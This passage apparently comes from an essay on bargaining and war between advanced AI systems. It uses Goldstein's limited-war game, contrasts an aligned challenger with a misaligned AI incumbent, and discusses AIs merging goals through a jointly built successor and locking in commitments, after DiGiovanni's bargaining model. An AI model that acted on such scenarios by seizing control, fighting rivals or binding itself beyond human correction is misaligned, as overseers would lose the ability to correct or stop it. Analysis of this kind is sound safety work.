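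A war might stay limited if both sides can find obvious stopping points. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits it, that side gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Limiting the war is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. Rivals find stopping points most easily when they have similar things to lose, such as cities. Two AI-run bases both have chip plants and power stations, so stopping points are easier to find between them than between AI and humans. But a challenger with one chip plant would lose all its chip production if it traded that plant for one of the incumbent's hundred, and an aligned challenger has people to protect while a misaligned incumbent may have nothing comparable.

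AIs may be able to make promises that governments can't. Dai has suggested that two AIs could merge their goals. They might do this by building a successor together that gives the challenger's goals, say, a tenth of the weight of the incumbent's. Once the successor took over, neither side could go back on the deal. Anthony DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) explores how AIs could bind themselves in advance, for instance by adopting a program that demands everything if it can prove the other side will give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. His model leaves out private information and assumes that every commitment is believable, so it removes both of Fearon's problems. War remains possible because each AI might commit before it knows what the other has committed to. If one has locked in a demand for 50 percent and the other a demand for 70, they fight a war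 that both wanted to avoid.
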